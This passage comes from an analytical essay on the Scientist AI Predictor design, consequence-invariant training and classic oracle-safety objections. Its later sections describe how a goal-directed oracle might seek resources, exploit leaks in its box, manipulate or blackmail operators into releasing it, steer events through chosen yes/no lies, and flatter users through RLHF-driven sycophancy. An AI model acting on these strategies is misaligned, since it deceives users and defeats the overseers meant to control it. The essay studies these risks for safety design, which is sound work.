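*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the plan into a three-stage pipeline. Contextualization rewrites the raw data to distinguish "source *S* said *X*" from "*X* is true". The Predictor then learns from the rewritten data to estimate probabilities, with help from an Explainer that suggests relevant hypotheses. Finally, a Scaffold of explicit code around the Predictor selects which questions to ask and which answers to release. The Scaffold includes a Guardrail, which withholds an answer when the Predictor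 estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

The Predictor deals with statements that are either true or false. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, an introduction from the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop the design, gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. In the paper's notation, *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the Predictor *Q* gives to a statement *y* in a context *x*. The number it should give comes from the Bayesian posterior,

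*P*ₙ(·) = *P*₀(· | *D*ₙ).

Here *D*ₙ is a dataset of *n* contextualized records, *P*₀ is the prior, and the dot stands for any statement. The prior covers causal models written in ordinary language, mathematics or code. It gives every model some probability but favours short ones. Once people have chosen the prior and the data, every question with a consistent context has exactly one correct probability. Predictions about the future also depend on the assumption that the underlying causal mechanisms will be the same as in the past, which Bengio and colleagues make a formal requirement.

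Training adjusts the Predictor to reduce an objective *J*, a number that measures how far it is from the target. The requirement is

*J*(*P*ₙ) = 0, and *J*(*Q*) > 0 for every *Q* other than *P*ₙ.

The requirement allows only one Predictor to reach a perfect score. If several could, something other than the evidence would have to decide between them. The requirement does not specify how to calculate *J*. The average squared difference between *Q* and *P*ₙ over all queries would satisfy it in theory, but calculating that difference requires already knowing *P*ₙ. A workable objective has to detect errors indirectly, for example through the products of prior and likelihood that a GFlowNet uses, or by penalizing probabilities that are inconsistent with one another and with the data. The training process must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it never favours a Predictor because of the effects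 of deploying its answers.

Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean that the Predictor is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", with outputs that depend on the prior, the range of possible models and the data, but not on the effects of the answer. Calibrated means that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% turn out to be true. Non-strategic means that the system doesn't adjust its probabilities to please the person asking or to influence what they do next. This differs from honesty in a person, which means reporting what they believe, because the Predictor counts as honest if its outputs match *P*ₙ, whatever else its network may represent internally.

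An honest answer can therefore be wrong. *P*ₙ may mislead because the data are thin, the prior is bad or no available model is correct, and *Q* may differ from *P*ₙ because training ran out of computing power. More informative data helps improve *P*ₙ, and more computation helps bring *Q* closer to it. An honest Predictor may also give a correct answer that nobody should release, so the Scaffold decides whether to withhold answers.

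Bengio and colleagues worry most about false confidence, which they define with a margin, ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the Predictor fails on a query when it gives a probability above 95% while *P*ₙ gives less than 90%, or below 5% while *P*ₙ gives more than 10%. They prove that if the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people will ask, the share of such failures approaches zero as training continues. They don't prove that training will achieve this convergence.

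### Keeping claims apart from facts

Language models learn to continue text written by people, who make mistakes, tell lies and pursue their own aims. Contextualization is supposed to keep the Predictor from copying any of this. It records direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements as facts. It records everything else as a communication act, meaning that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, as Fornasiere and colleagues point out, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though it does not.

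Suppose *X* is the claim that a new alloy resists rust, and its prior probability is 20%. A manufacturer, a trade magazine and a laboratory all assert *X*. The manufacturer would assert *X* 90% of the time whether or not it were true. The magazine would assert it 60% of the time if it were true and 30% if it were false, and the laboratory 80% and 10%. Dividing each source's rate if *X* is true by its rate if *X* is false gives ratios of 1, 2 and 8. If the sources reach their conclusions independently, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, by the ratio for each source that has asserted *X*.

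| Records in the dataset | Odds that *X* is true | Probability of *X* | Probability that these sources asserted *X* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's claim | 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 | 20% | 100% |
| The manufacturer's and the magazine's | 1/4 × 1 × 2 = 1/2 | 33% | 100% |
| All three | 1/4 × 1 × 2 × 8 = 4 | 80% | 100% |

The last column never changes, because the records establish only who said what. The probability of *X* depends on how reliable the sources are. If the laboratory were no better than the magazine, its ratio would also be 2, and all three claims together would raise the probability of *X* only to 50%. In the actual system, the Predictor would have to learn these percentages from the rest of the data, for instance by comparing a laboratory's earlier claims with later measurements. The records include source, place and date to make this possible.

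Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with texts claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on them would learn to repeat the claim, while the Predictor would mainly learn more about the people who make it. But this works only if the Predictor accounts for the fact that the texts are not independent. If ten magazines copied one article about the alloy, the correct probability of *X*, without the laboratory's report, would stay at 33%. If the Predictor treated them as ten independent judgements, the odds would be 1/4 × 2¹⁰ = 256, and the probability would reach 99.6%. Contextualization preserves the information needed to avoid this error, such as dates and sources, but the causal model still has to use it.

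Somebody also has to decide what counts as a fact. Bengio and colleagues treat statements of scientific theories as communication acts, so that the Predictor isn't forced to accept the current consensus. However, they also give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero adds "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are well established, but neither is a single measurement, a program's output or a mathematical proof. The choice matters because every factual record has probability 1 under *P*ₙ, and no amount of other evidence can lower that probability if the record is wrong. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and they recommend checking the data for suspicious records and withholding answers when the uncertainty is large.

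### What the Explainer adds

Most human writing would enter the dataset as communication acts, which record that someone asserted something, but users want to know what is true. The Predictor therefore has to learn about statements it never observes directly, which statisticians call latent variables. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that may help to explain a query. Whenever a record shows that someone asserted *X*, the Explainer must include "*X* is true" among its proposals. The Predictor then estimates the probability that *X* is true, and training adjusts that estimate according to how well it helps to account for the records.

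The Explainer also helps when users ask questions. Suppose someone asks whether a railing made of the alloy will rust within ten years, and the Explainer proposes *X* as a relevant statement. The Predictor gives *X* a probability of 80%. It gives the railing a 5% chance of rusting if *X* is true and a 60% chance if *X* is false. The combined answer is

0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.16.

A realistic explanation involves too many latent statements for the system to check every combination of truth values, so it samples truth values using the Predictor's probabilities and averages the results. Bengio and colleagues compare the Predictor's immediate answer to intuition and the longer calculation to deliberate reasoning. Users can also inspect the statements used to produce the answer.

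Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the two parts the generator and the estimator, argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the estimator judges them properly. This holds for an exact estimator, because every choice of latent statement then gives the same answer. Suppose the generator ignores *X* and uses the statement that the railing stands near the sea. If that has a probability of 50%, and the railing has a 26% chance of rusting there and a 6% chance elsewhere, the answer is again 16%. But a real Predictor makes errors, and if it put the chance of rust near the sea at 40%, the answer would rise to 23%. A generator that kept choosing statements on which the Predictor was wrong could therefore bias the answers, even though it states no probabilities itself.

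A more basic uncertainty is how the Predictor would learn to interpret "*X* is true". Training might lead it to treat this as "a well-informed person would say *X*", which would make it an imitator of experts after all. Bengio and colleagues think this unlikely, because one fact about the world can explain many records at once. If the alloy resists rust, that fact explains the laboratory's report, the condition of old railings and the complaints of a rival manufacturer, while a model based only on what people say would have to explain each separately. A distorted interpretation should also be inconsistent with paraphrases, translations, measurements and logical consequences of the same claim. They describe these arguments as informal and the conclusion as an assumption to test.

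One proposed test is to ask about the same claim in two forms, "*X* is true" and "*S* said *X*", and check that the answers differ where they should. Others are to rephrase or translate a question to see whether the answer stays the same, and to look for contradictions between related answers. These tests work best where people already know the truth, so good results would be weaker evidence about the questions for which a superhuman Predictor would be most valuable.

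### How the authors place their work beside earlier oracles

In 2025, Bengio's group described its design as similar to the oracles proposed in 2012 and 2017. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues drew a sharper contrast, saying that earlier researchers tried to get the benefits of a disinterested oracle by containing a fully formed superintelligence. They want to "train the AI within the box" instead, so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. The box is the training process, which uses a fixed dataset and receives no signal about the effects of the Predictor's answers.

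That is a fair description of the 2012 paper, which assumed that the oracle had goals, and of the 2017 model, in which escaping brought the highest possible reward, but it leaves out the discussion that followed. Wei Dai had already recast the counterfactual oracle as a training method in 2019, and Paul Christiano had defended it by arguing about which models gradient descent favours. The attention to training is therefore less new than the training target. The Predictor learns from existing data, so unlike a counterfactual oracle it needs no erasures. Observations made after deployment can be used for training only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later run.

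The Predictor could also answer a wider range of questions than the counterfactual oracle, which is limited to quantities that a scoring system can observe later. For example, the Predictor could estimate whether a witness meant to deceive the court, which nobody can observe directly. No later observation would show whether such an answer was right, so users would have to trust that the posterior is sensible and that the Predictor is close to it.

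Scientist AI keeps some of the precautions from 2012 in a different form. The fixed dataset resembles the read-only data that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommended, and a Predictor without memory does not need to be reset between questions. Bengio and colleagues also credit a method of "counterfactual disconnection" to 2017 guidelines on AI containment by James Babcock and two co-authors. Fornasiere and colleagues cite Armstrong and O'Rorke as a source for their way of handling predictions that affect their own outcomes.

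### What exists in late 2026

Much of the design is still a specification. Bengio and colleagues list what contextualization must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it. This is a large gap, because the method has to sort an enormous amount of text correctly, identify sources and decide which statements are claims before the Predictor learns anything. Software would need a good understanding of language to do this well. If a present-day language model did the sorting, its mistakes and biases could pass into the records.

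Researchers have trained networks to sample causal models approximately from a Bayesian posterior, but as of February 2025, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they had done so only for short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than the leading AI models. *P*ₙ covers every causal model that people could write down, and Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can compute it exactly. They leave it to future work to measure how far a Predictor with limited computing power would be from it. They argue that a Predictor could in principle match the predictive abilities of a language model with the same data and computing power, since contextualization adds information without removing any, but they have not tested whether current training methods achieve this. Their safety theorem, which bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous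 Predictor, depends on quantities that nobody can yet calculate directly.

Bengio and colleagues also have a less ambitious near-term plan, which is to fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses and use the result as a guardrail for other AI systems. This could be ready sooner but would offer weaker assurances, because the starting model has already learned to imitate people. In the full design, the Predictor starts from random values and is never trained as an ordinary language model. They suggest that experiments with a fine-tuned language model could still show whether contextualized data and the new objective make a system safer or better at reasoning.

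Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. LawZero's *Research* page lists a study in which language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters detected disturbances that researchers introduced into their internal activity. The study is relevant to whether a model could recognise that it is in training, but it used existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, so it did not test the Predictor. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and that Scientist AI will serve first as a guardrail. The article does not say whether these products will use a Predictor trained from scratch or a fine-tuned language model.

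## Seeking resources in order to be accurate

The oldest objection to oracles is that they would try to gain resources so that they could answer more accurately. It rests on four premises:

1. The oracle's goal is to give accurate answers.
2. More computing power, more data or a more predictable world would make its answers more accurate.
3. The oracle has some means of obtaining these things, such as a flaw in its box or an answer that persuades people to provide them.
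4. They would come soon enough to improve a score that counts for the oracle.

If all four are true, acquiring resources is an instrumental subgoal for the oracle, even if it pursues exactly the harmless goal its designers gave it.

Suppose an oracle forecasts a town's peak electricity demand in megawatts, and its penalty is the square of its error. Because its computing power is limited, its forecast is 5 megawatts away from the best forecast its data would support, which adds 25 to the expected penalty. The rest of the expected penalty comes from things the oracle doesn't know.

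| Source of error | Expected penalty | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is not the best one the data support | 25 | More computing power |
| The oracle has no weather measurements | 64 | More data |
| Households use electricity unpredictably | 36 | A fixed quota for every household |

An agent that wants to reduce the total of 125 would benefit from all three remedies. Once it has enough computing power and data, it can improve further only by controlling what people do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises this concern about an oracle that maximizes its long-term accuracy, since making the world more predictable might be a good strategy.

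Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that systems that seek goals will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. They will also tend to prevent corruption of whatever measures their success, which for an oracle would be the system that scores its answers. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He expects them in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", but his argument assumes that the system seeks goals, so it applies to an oracle only if the oracle has a goal.

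Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis has the same starting point. Gallow's analysis concerns agents with randomly selected desires, so it has little bearing on this objection, which specifies the desire.

The older designs accept that the oracle has accuracy as a goal and try to make that goal harmless. Boxing removes the oracle's means of acquiring resources but leaves the goal in place, so one overlooked channel may be enough for the oracle to acquire them.

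If an oracle's reward depends on a single answer, extra hardware helps only if the oracle gets it before answering. If the answer is scored a year later, the oracle would also benefit from anything that makes the coming year more predictable. A counterfactual oracle cannot make the year more predictable through its answer, because nobody reads the answers that are scored, but it could still do so by exploiting a leak in the box.

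Bengio and colleagues accept that a capable system with a persistent goal tends to develop instrumental subgoals, even if that goal is to predict accurately. They argue that training can make Scientist AI's Predictor accurate without giving it that goal.

### Accuracy as a test and as a goal

A factory that tests its thermometers and discards the bad ones ends up with accurate thermometers, but none of them is trying to be accurate. Training a Predictor is also a process of selection, although it adjusts one network many times instead of discarding whole instruments. The training algorithm solves the problem

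choose *Q* to minimize *J*(*Q*), with the dataset *D*ₙ and the prior *P*₀ fixed.

An agent that wants accurate forecasts solves a different one:

choose an action *a* to minimize the expected error of its forecasts, given that it does *a*.

Buying a weather station is a possible value of *a* but not of *Q*, which is only a table of probabilities for questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* draws a similar contrast between reinforcement learning and the training of a Scientist AI. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for the results of its actions, and the agent can alter the world to increase its reward. Training a Scientist AI alters only the network's internal parameters, and everything it works on is inside the computer.

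The choice of target also removes much of the benefit that resources would bring. Training moves the Predictor towards the posterior given the data it has, and that posterior already reflects the uncertainty those data leave. In the electricity example, a Predictor that gives the right probability to each possible level of demand has *J* = 0, although demand remains uncertain. *J* does not include the 64 for missing weather data or the 36 for unpredictable households. More data would give the Predictor a different target, *P*ₙ′, without improving its score on the present one.

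More computation during training, by contrast, would lower *J* by bringing *Q* closer to *P*ₙ, and the design depends on this. A Predictor that wanted a low *J* would therefore still benefit from extra hardware. But the designers decide how much to provide, and the Predictor's answers don't affect that decision during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that even if the designers used reinforcement learning to choose the training settings, each run would still be confined to a fixed environment inside the computer.

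LawZero attributes the Predictor's power to "disinterest in anything other than accuracy of its predictions over previous observations". Taken literally, this means the Predictor is still interested in past accuracy, and an agent with that interest could want more computing power or try to replace difficult records with easy ones. The argument depends on the stronger claim that accuracy is only the standard by which training selects the Predictor. LawZero comes closer to this claim in its definition of "care", by which a system cares about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in some way.

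### Consequence-invariant training

LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also wants to predict the result. The player can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. Training that rewarded a Predictor for forecasts that came true after their release would favour influencing the outcome to match the forecast as much as forecasting it honestly.

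Consequence-invariant training is meant to exclude such rewards. In its plain form, it forbids rewarding, penalizing, ranking or selecting a Predictor during training because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences have happened, are predicted or are merely wanted. Bengio and colleagues apply this requirement to the objective, to the update rule that changes the network after each batch of examples, and to the choice among checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

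The developers fix the dataset before training starts and do not feed reactions to released answers back into the objective. They choose among checkpoints only by measurements on the fixed data. If two checkpoints fit the data equally well but one made better forecasts during a public trial, the developers must not use the trial to choose between them, because that checkpoint's forecasts might have influenced the outcomes.

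The rule allows the Predictor to forecast consequences. Training can include questions about what would happen if someone released a certain answer, and can penalize a probability that differs from the one given by *P*ₙ. It must not penalize the Predictor because the answer would have bad results. The Guardrail depends on this distinction because it uses the Predictor's estimate of how much harm an answer would do. If training had rewarded the Predictor for avoiding harm, the Predictor could have learned to report a low risk instead of the true one.

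The Predictor's lack of memory between queries also makes acquiring resources harder, because that usually takes many steps. A single answer might persuade someone to buy a computer, but a longer plan would need some record of what had already happened.

That protection is only partial, because the context can contain such a record. Users may describe earlier conversations, and the Guardrail's queries may include a history of previous queries. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a hidden agent might try to work out its situation from the wording of a question. It recommends not mentioning the AI in the question where possible, and otherwise specifying that the AI is disconnected from the world.

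Together these rules remove every explicit reward for gaining resources, which answers the objection as it applies to the training signal. They cannot guarantee that the trained network has no goals, since an inner optimizer might arise without such a reward. Bengio and colleagues also give a stricter definition of consequence-invariance, based on symmetries between possible futures, but they have not worked out exactly how it relates to the plain rule.

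### Separating explanations from forecasts

The objective itself could let consequences influence the Predictor in a less obvious way. A Predictor uses its beliefs about how the world works to forecast the future. If an error in a forecast could change those beliefs, training might adjust the Predictor's account of the past to suit its forecasts about deployment.

Bengio and colleagues suggest preventing this by splitting the objective:

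*J*(*Q*) = *J*_past(*Q*_past; *D*ₙ) + *J*_future(*Q*_future; sg(*Q*_past)).

*Q*_past contains the Predictor's probabilities for the records, their causes and the hidden facts and mechanisms that explain them. *Q*_future contains its probabilities for later events, including the effects of its own released answers. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, an operation that makes the training algorithm treat a number as a constant when another part of the calculation uses it. Forecasts therefore depend on beliefs about the past, but training does not use forecast errors to correct those beliefs.

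The alloy railing gives a small example. Let *a* be the probability that the alloy resists rust, which the records put at 0.80, and let *b* be the forecast that the railing will rust within ten years. With the same chances of rust as before, 5% and 60%, *b* should equal 0.05*a* + 0.60(1 − *a*), or 0.60 − 0.55*a*. With squared errors, the two parts of the objective are

*J*_past = (*a* − 0.80)² and *J*_future = (*b* − 0.60 + 0.55*a*)².

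Suppose *a* is already correct but *b* is 0.40 instead of 0.16. The slope of *J*_future is 0.48 with respect to *b* and 0.264 with respect to *a*. A training step of size 0.1 subtracts a tenth of each slope.

| | Belief about the alloy, *a* | Forecast for the railing, *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| After an ordinary step | 0.774 | 0.352 |
| After a step with the stop-gradient | 0.800 | 0.352 |

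An ordinary gradient step makes the belief worse to bring it closer to a bad forecast. The stop-gradient holds the belief fixed, so only the forecast changes. Both methods have the same perfect solution, *a* = 0.80 and *b* = 0.16, so the difference matters before training reaches that solution, or if it never does. *J*_future does not require observing the future, because it compares a forecast with what the learned mechanisms imply. This works only if the mechanisms that operated in the past continue to operate.

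In the example, *a* and *b* are separate numbers. A neural network would normally compute both with many of the same weights, so correcting the forecast could still disturb the belief. *J*_past would counteract the disturbance but might not remove all of it. Bengio and colleagues present the split as one sufficient way to meet the plain requirement and accept other methods that have the same effect. They have not yet analysed whether the split meets the stricter definition.

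### When the results of deployment become data

A Predictor that learned nothing new would go out of date, so its developers will eventually want to train another on more recent records. Some of these records will describe events that the first Predictor helped to bring about. Bengio and colleagues allow these events into the later training run only as ordinary records. They argue that this doesn't encourage the first Predictor to manipulate events, because its training used only its own fixed dataset and so never rewarded attempts to influence what data people would collect later.

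The formal model has the same structure. A Predictor's released answers cannot affect its own training records, but they can affect those of a later Predictor. The later Predictor should then learn about those answers as it learns about any other cause.

To account for the effects of earlier answers, a new Predictor needs a log of those answers in its dataset. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 10% chance of failing within a year, which rises to 60% if a Predictor publishes a warning about it. If the Predictor publishes warnings about all of them, about 60 will fail instead of 10. If the new dataset includes the warnings, the next Predictor may be able to infer that they contributed to the failures. If the dataset omits them, the Predictor may conclude that such banks usually fail and issue new warnings with greater confidence. This can happen even if no Predictor has goals.

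The reply also depends on how separate the training runs are. Developers might save money by starting the second run from the first Predictor's weights. Training would then correct the weights behind forecasts that failed, but would barely change those behind forecasts that fulfilled themselves, because the new records agree with those forecasts. Over several generations, this could preserve habits that make forecasts come true, even though no run explicitly rewards influence. Starting each run from new random weights would stop these habits from being passed on through the weights. Bengio and colleagues rule out starting from a pre-trained language model, but that alone does not rule out starting from an earlier Predictor.

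### Keeping the version that worked best

Developers normally compare several versions of a product and keep the one that does best in use. Suppose they have 100 Predictors that fit the fixed data equally well. For 99 of them, 80% of forecasts come true after release. The other makes errors that happen to influence its readers, and 85% of its forecasts come true. If the developers choose a Predictor at random, they have a 1% chance of picking the influential one. If they test all 100 in use for long enough and keep the most accurate, they will almost certainly pick it.

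This selection would favour influence even if none of the candidates had a goal. Making 100 variations on the winner and repeating the trial could strengthen the effect. Some of the variations might make their forecasts come true by encouraging people to collect more data or behave more predictably, both of which were concerns in the original objection.

Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude this practice. Their rule forbids choosing among checkpoints by errors measured after deployment, and they also say that deployment outcomes must not influence which future Predictors are selected. They separately assume that people choose the prior and the dataset only for reasons that bear on what is true. Without this assumption, a developer could follow the rule during training and still alter the prior because an earlier version had been popular.

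The reply is sound if developers follow its rule, but they would have to disregard the evidence that businesses usually find most persuasive. A company that sells forecasts will know which version its customers preferred, and competition between companies may produce the same selection even if none of them intends it. The rule is easier to enforce inside a training program than in decisions about which project gets more money.

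Developers can still learn from a Predictor that performs badly. They can add the outcomes to a larger dataset, train new candidates on it and compare those candidates. They should leave the old Predictor out of the comparison, because some of the new records may match its forecasts only because people acted on those forecasts. They can also change the Scaffold, which may take consequences into account as long as its criteria are explicit and auditable.

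### Recommending experiments

The objection about resources has most force when users ask an AI what they should find out next. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a cycle in which Scientist AI forms theories, a separate experiment generator suggests ways to distinguish them, and people carry out the experiments and add the results to the data. The generator's score is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the theories:

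information gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the result.

Scientists can measure uncertainty in bits, with 1 bit for two equally likely theories and 0 for certainty. For the stopped pump, a 20% chance of a worn seal and an 80% chance of a blocked filter amount to 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Looking for a puddle would leave an average of 0.42 bits, a gain of 0.30. Opening the pump would settle the question, a gain of 0.72. A generator that suggested each experiment with probability proportional to its information gain would suggest opening the pump 71% of the time.

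The generator is selected for finding ways to reduce uncertainty, so missing data counts against its score. Unless its designers subtract the cost of each experiment from that score, it will tend to favour larger experiments, because a study that includes everything in a smaller one can never have a lower expected information gain. Unlike the neutral Predictor, the generator favours one outcome over another, which is a form of goal-directedness by the definition that Bengio's group uses.

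The group's main protection is to train the generator in simulation. The generator suggests an experiment, the world model supplies a theory that might be true, and Scientist AI predicts the result as if that theory were correct. A second network learns from many such cases to estimate information gain, and its estimates are used to train the generator. Training therefore rewards the generator for suggesting experiments with high estimated information gain, whether or not anyone performs them, and does not reward it for persuading people to accept its suggestions.

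People also decide which experiments to run, and the Guardrail is supposed to reject dangerous or unethical ones. A request for a larger telescope is then an open proposal that someone can refuse. The AI might also suggest tampering with its sources of information, a risk the group recognizes. The group proposes to exclude such tampering from the permitted experiments and to treat the AI's own computations as outside the imagined world in which the experiments take place. Somebody would still have to define tampering well enough to recognize it in an unfamiliar experiment.

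Bengio and colleagues return to the problem in 2026 because a useful system may have to search databases, run programs and gather information as it works. They would have the Scaffold or people do this. A tool may supply information for the current query, though any new documents it brings in must first be contextualized. But the results must not be used to train the Predictor in a way that teaches it to steer the world through its requests. If the Predictor learned from such interaction and its later effects, they say, the arguments for its safety would no longer apply.

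They also allow a learned component to select the tools, provided that its success is measured by improvement in *J*, not by some effect in the world. This limits what the component can gain, but more computing power improves *J*, so a component selected for improving *J* would have a use for more of it. To limit its requests, the designers would have to restrict the tools and computing time available for each query, which is a form of boxing.

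## Choosing answers for their effect on the reader

Even with limited tools and computing time, an oracle can influence the people who read its answers. To do this strategically, it needs a goal beyond the answer itself, a model of its readers good enough to predict their reactions, and some freedom in what it says. With all three, it can choose the answer whose predicted effects best serve its goal. That answer may be false, but a true answer can also steer readers toward the goal.

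Armstrong and O'Rourke list methods such an oracle might use, including trickery, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers that change the world in small ways that eventually lead to the oracle's release. They cite informal experiments as evidence that people are vulnerable. In these, one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another to let it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. These experiments cannot show how often a real operator would give in, but they are a reason not to assume that none would.

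It is difficult to remove a system's model of the reader, because any system that forecasts elections or markets well has to predict how people respond to information, and Scientist AI is supposed to do this too. A defence therefore has to remove the system's goal, its freedom to choose between answers, or the benefit it gets from the reader's response. The low-bandwidth oracle has less freedom, and the counterfactual oracle gets no benefit. Bengio and colleagues hope to give Scientist AI no goal and almost no freedom.

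### Steering events with yes and no

An argument from forum discussions holds that even the least freedom an oracle can have, answering only yes or no, is too much. Suppose a superintelligent oracle with a goal of its own answers correctly for a long time, until people trust it completely. It then works out a procedure that would achieve its goal. A string of zeros and ones can encode any finite procedure, and people can recover the string by asking whether each bit in turn is 1. Over enough questions the oracle can give them the whole procedure, and they carry it out because they trust it.

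Limiting each of an oracle's answers does not limit how much it can convey in total. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million messages, and 8,000 can spell out a one-kilobyte program.

The weak step concerns the questions, because people choose them. The answers to "Will it rain on Tuesday?" and "Is this tumour malignant?" don't spell out a program in any order, so somebody has to ask for the program bit by bit. A user might well do this to get around the restriction, for example to obtain software for a power grid, and the oracle could then supply different software from what the user wanted. But the user would then have reopened the wide channel that the designers closed.

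An oracle could also influence people more subtly, without a hidden program. People make decisions based on its answers, and each decision affects what they ask next. Ten decisions in a row, each between two options, can lead to 1,024 different situations, and an oracle that foresaw them could lie wherever a false answer would advance its plan. Spot checks make plans that need many lies risky. If people check a tenth of the answers at random, a plan that needs 20 false answers has a 12% chance of going unnoticed, and one that needs 100 has a chance of about 1 in 38,000. But a plan that needs only three has a 73% chance, and checks are useless for questions whose answers nobody can verify independently. People could also fix all the questions in advance, so that no answer affects a later question, but they would still eventually act on the answers.

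The argument also assumes a goal that lasts through the whole series of answers, which an episodic reward is meant to prevent, and it does not explain where that goal would come from. It still refutes the idea that short answers are safe no matter how many of them people collect.

### One correct number

An engineer asked whether a bridge is safe could truthfully mention its age, its last inspection or the state of the river bed, and each would leave a different impression. The Predictor has no such choice because it returns the probability of a stated claim, and the prior, the data and the question together determine the correct value. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats having a single correct answer as critical because, if several answers were equally correct, a hidden agent could choose among them by their effects without being penalized in training.

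If the correct probability that the bridge will fail is 20%, a Predictor that reports 35% to alarm the council has made an error, and the training objective penalizes errors whatever their cause. A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly could not adjust its answers to influence the council, even if it contained a perfect model of the council.

The objective does not always have a unique answer. If a question's context contradicts the data, the probability is undefined and every number satisfies the objective equally well. This happens with some questions that assume the AI's output is deleted. The proposed remedy is for the Guardrail to detect and reject such questions. A forecast that affects its own outcome may also have several self-consistent values, but the design handles that problem separately.

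The correct probability may depend on what the user thinks, but only to the extent that the user's opinion is evidence. Suppose a claim has a probability of 20%, and people are 1.5 times as likely to assert it when it is true as when it is false. If the context records that the user believes the claim, the odds rise from 1/4 to 3/8. The correct answer is then 27%, even if the user would like to hear 90%.

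Consequence-invariant training excludes all consequences of releasing an answer from the objective, including the user's approval, so it does not reward the Predictor for choosing answers that please people. Ratings could still enter a later dataset as records that somebody liked an answer. A Predictor trained on that dataset would learn what people like to hear but would not be rewarded for saying it.

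### Chatbots and approval

Developers train most chatbots differently, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After the model has learned from text, people compare pairs of its answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot further to give answers that the second model scores highly. People may prefer answers that agree with them, so this training can teach the chatbot to affirm a user's views at the expense of accuracy, even without an explicit instruction to flatter. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

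Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this training makes the tendency stronger. In their idealized model, the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* after training is proportional to

*π*₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(β*r*(*x*, *y*)).

Here *π*₀ is the probability before this stage, *r* is the learned reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot initially agrees in 40% of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. If every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5β). With β = 1 the chatbot agrees 52% of the time, and with β = 4 it agrees 83% of the time. If corrections earned more, training would make it less sycophantic. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common and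 shifted behaviour in every configuration considered.

Sycophantic models do not treat the user's opinion as a Bayesian would. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with an incorrect belief the user had expressed 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference. If the models had weighed the opinion as evidence, they should have given an expert's more weight.

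Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared what a model gets right with what its users like. They ran GPT-5.4-mini under four conditions. In one it was told to put accuracy over agreement, in two it was told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and in the baseline it had no special instructions. They tested each version on neutral general-knowledge questions, on a separate set of questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, and on 1,591 conflicts that each party described in turn.

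| Instructions | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after repeated pressure | Found neither party at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The four versions did about equally well without pressure from the user, so their differences under pressure come from how readily they give in rather than how much they know.

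In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. On five-point scales, people who used the objective version rated it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on average, while those who used the baseline rated it 4.41 and 4.26. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline, which was already quite agreeable. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes similar earlier findings that users rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use them again.

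A developer who chose among the four versions by user ratings would have rejected the one that best kept to correct answers. These ratings do not prove that people prefer false answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks. Their instructions also changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so users may have rated the objective version lower only because it seemed cold.

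But removing ratings may not be enough. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages in the training of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three benchmarks for a total of nine comparisons. After the models had learned from general text and example conversations, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training increased the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

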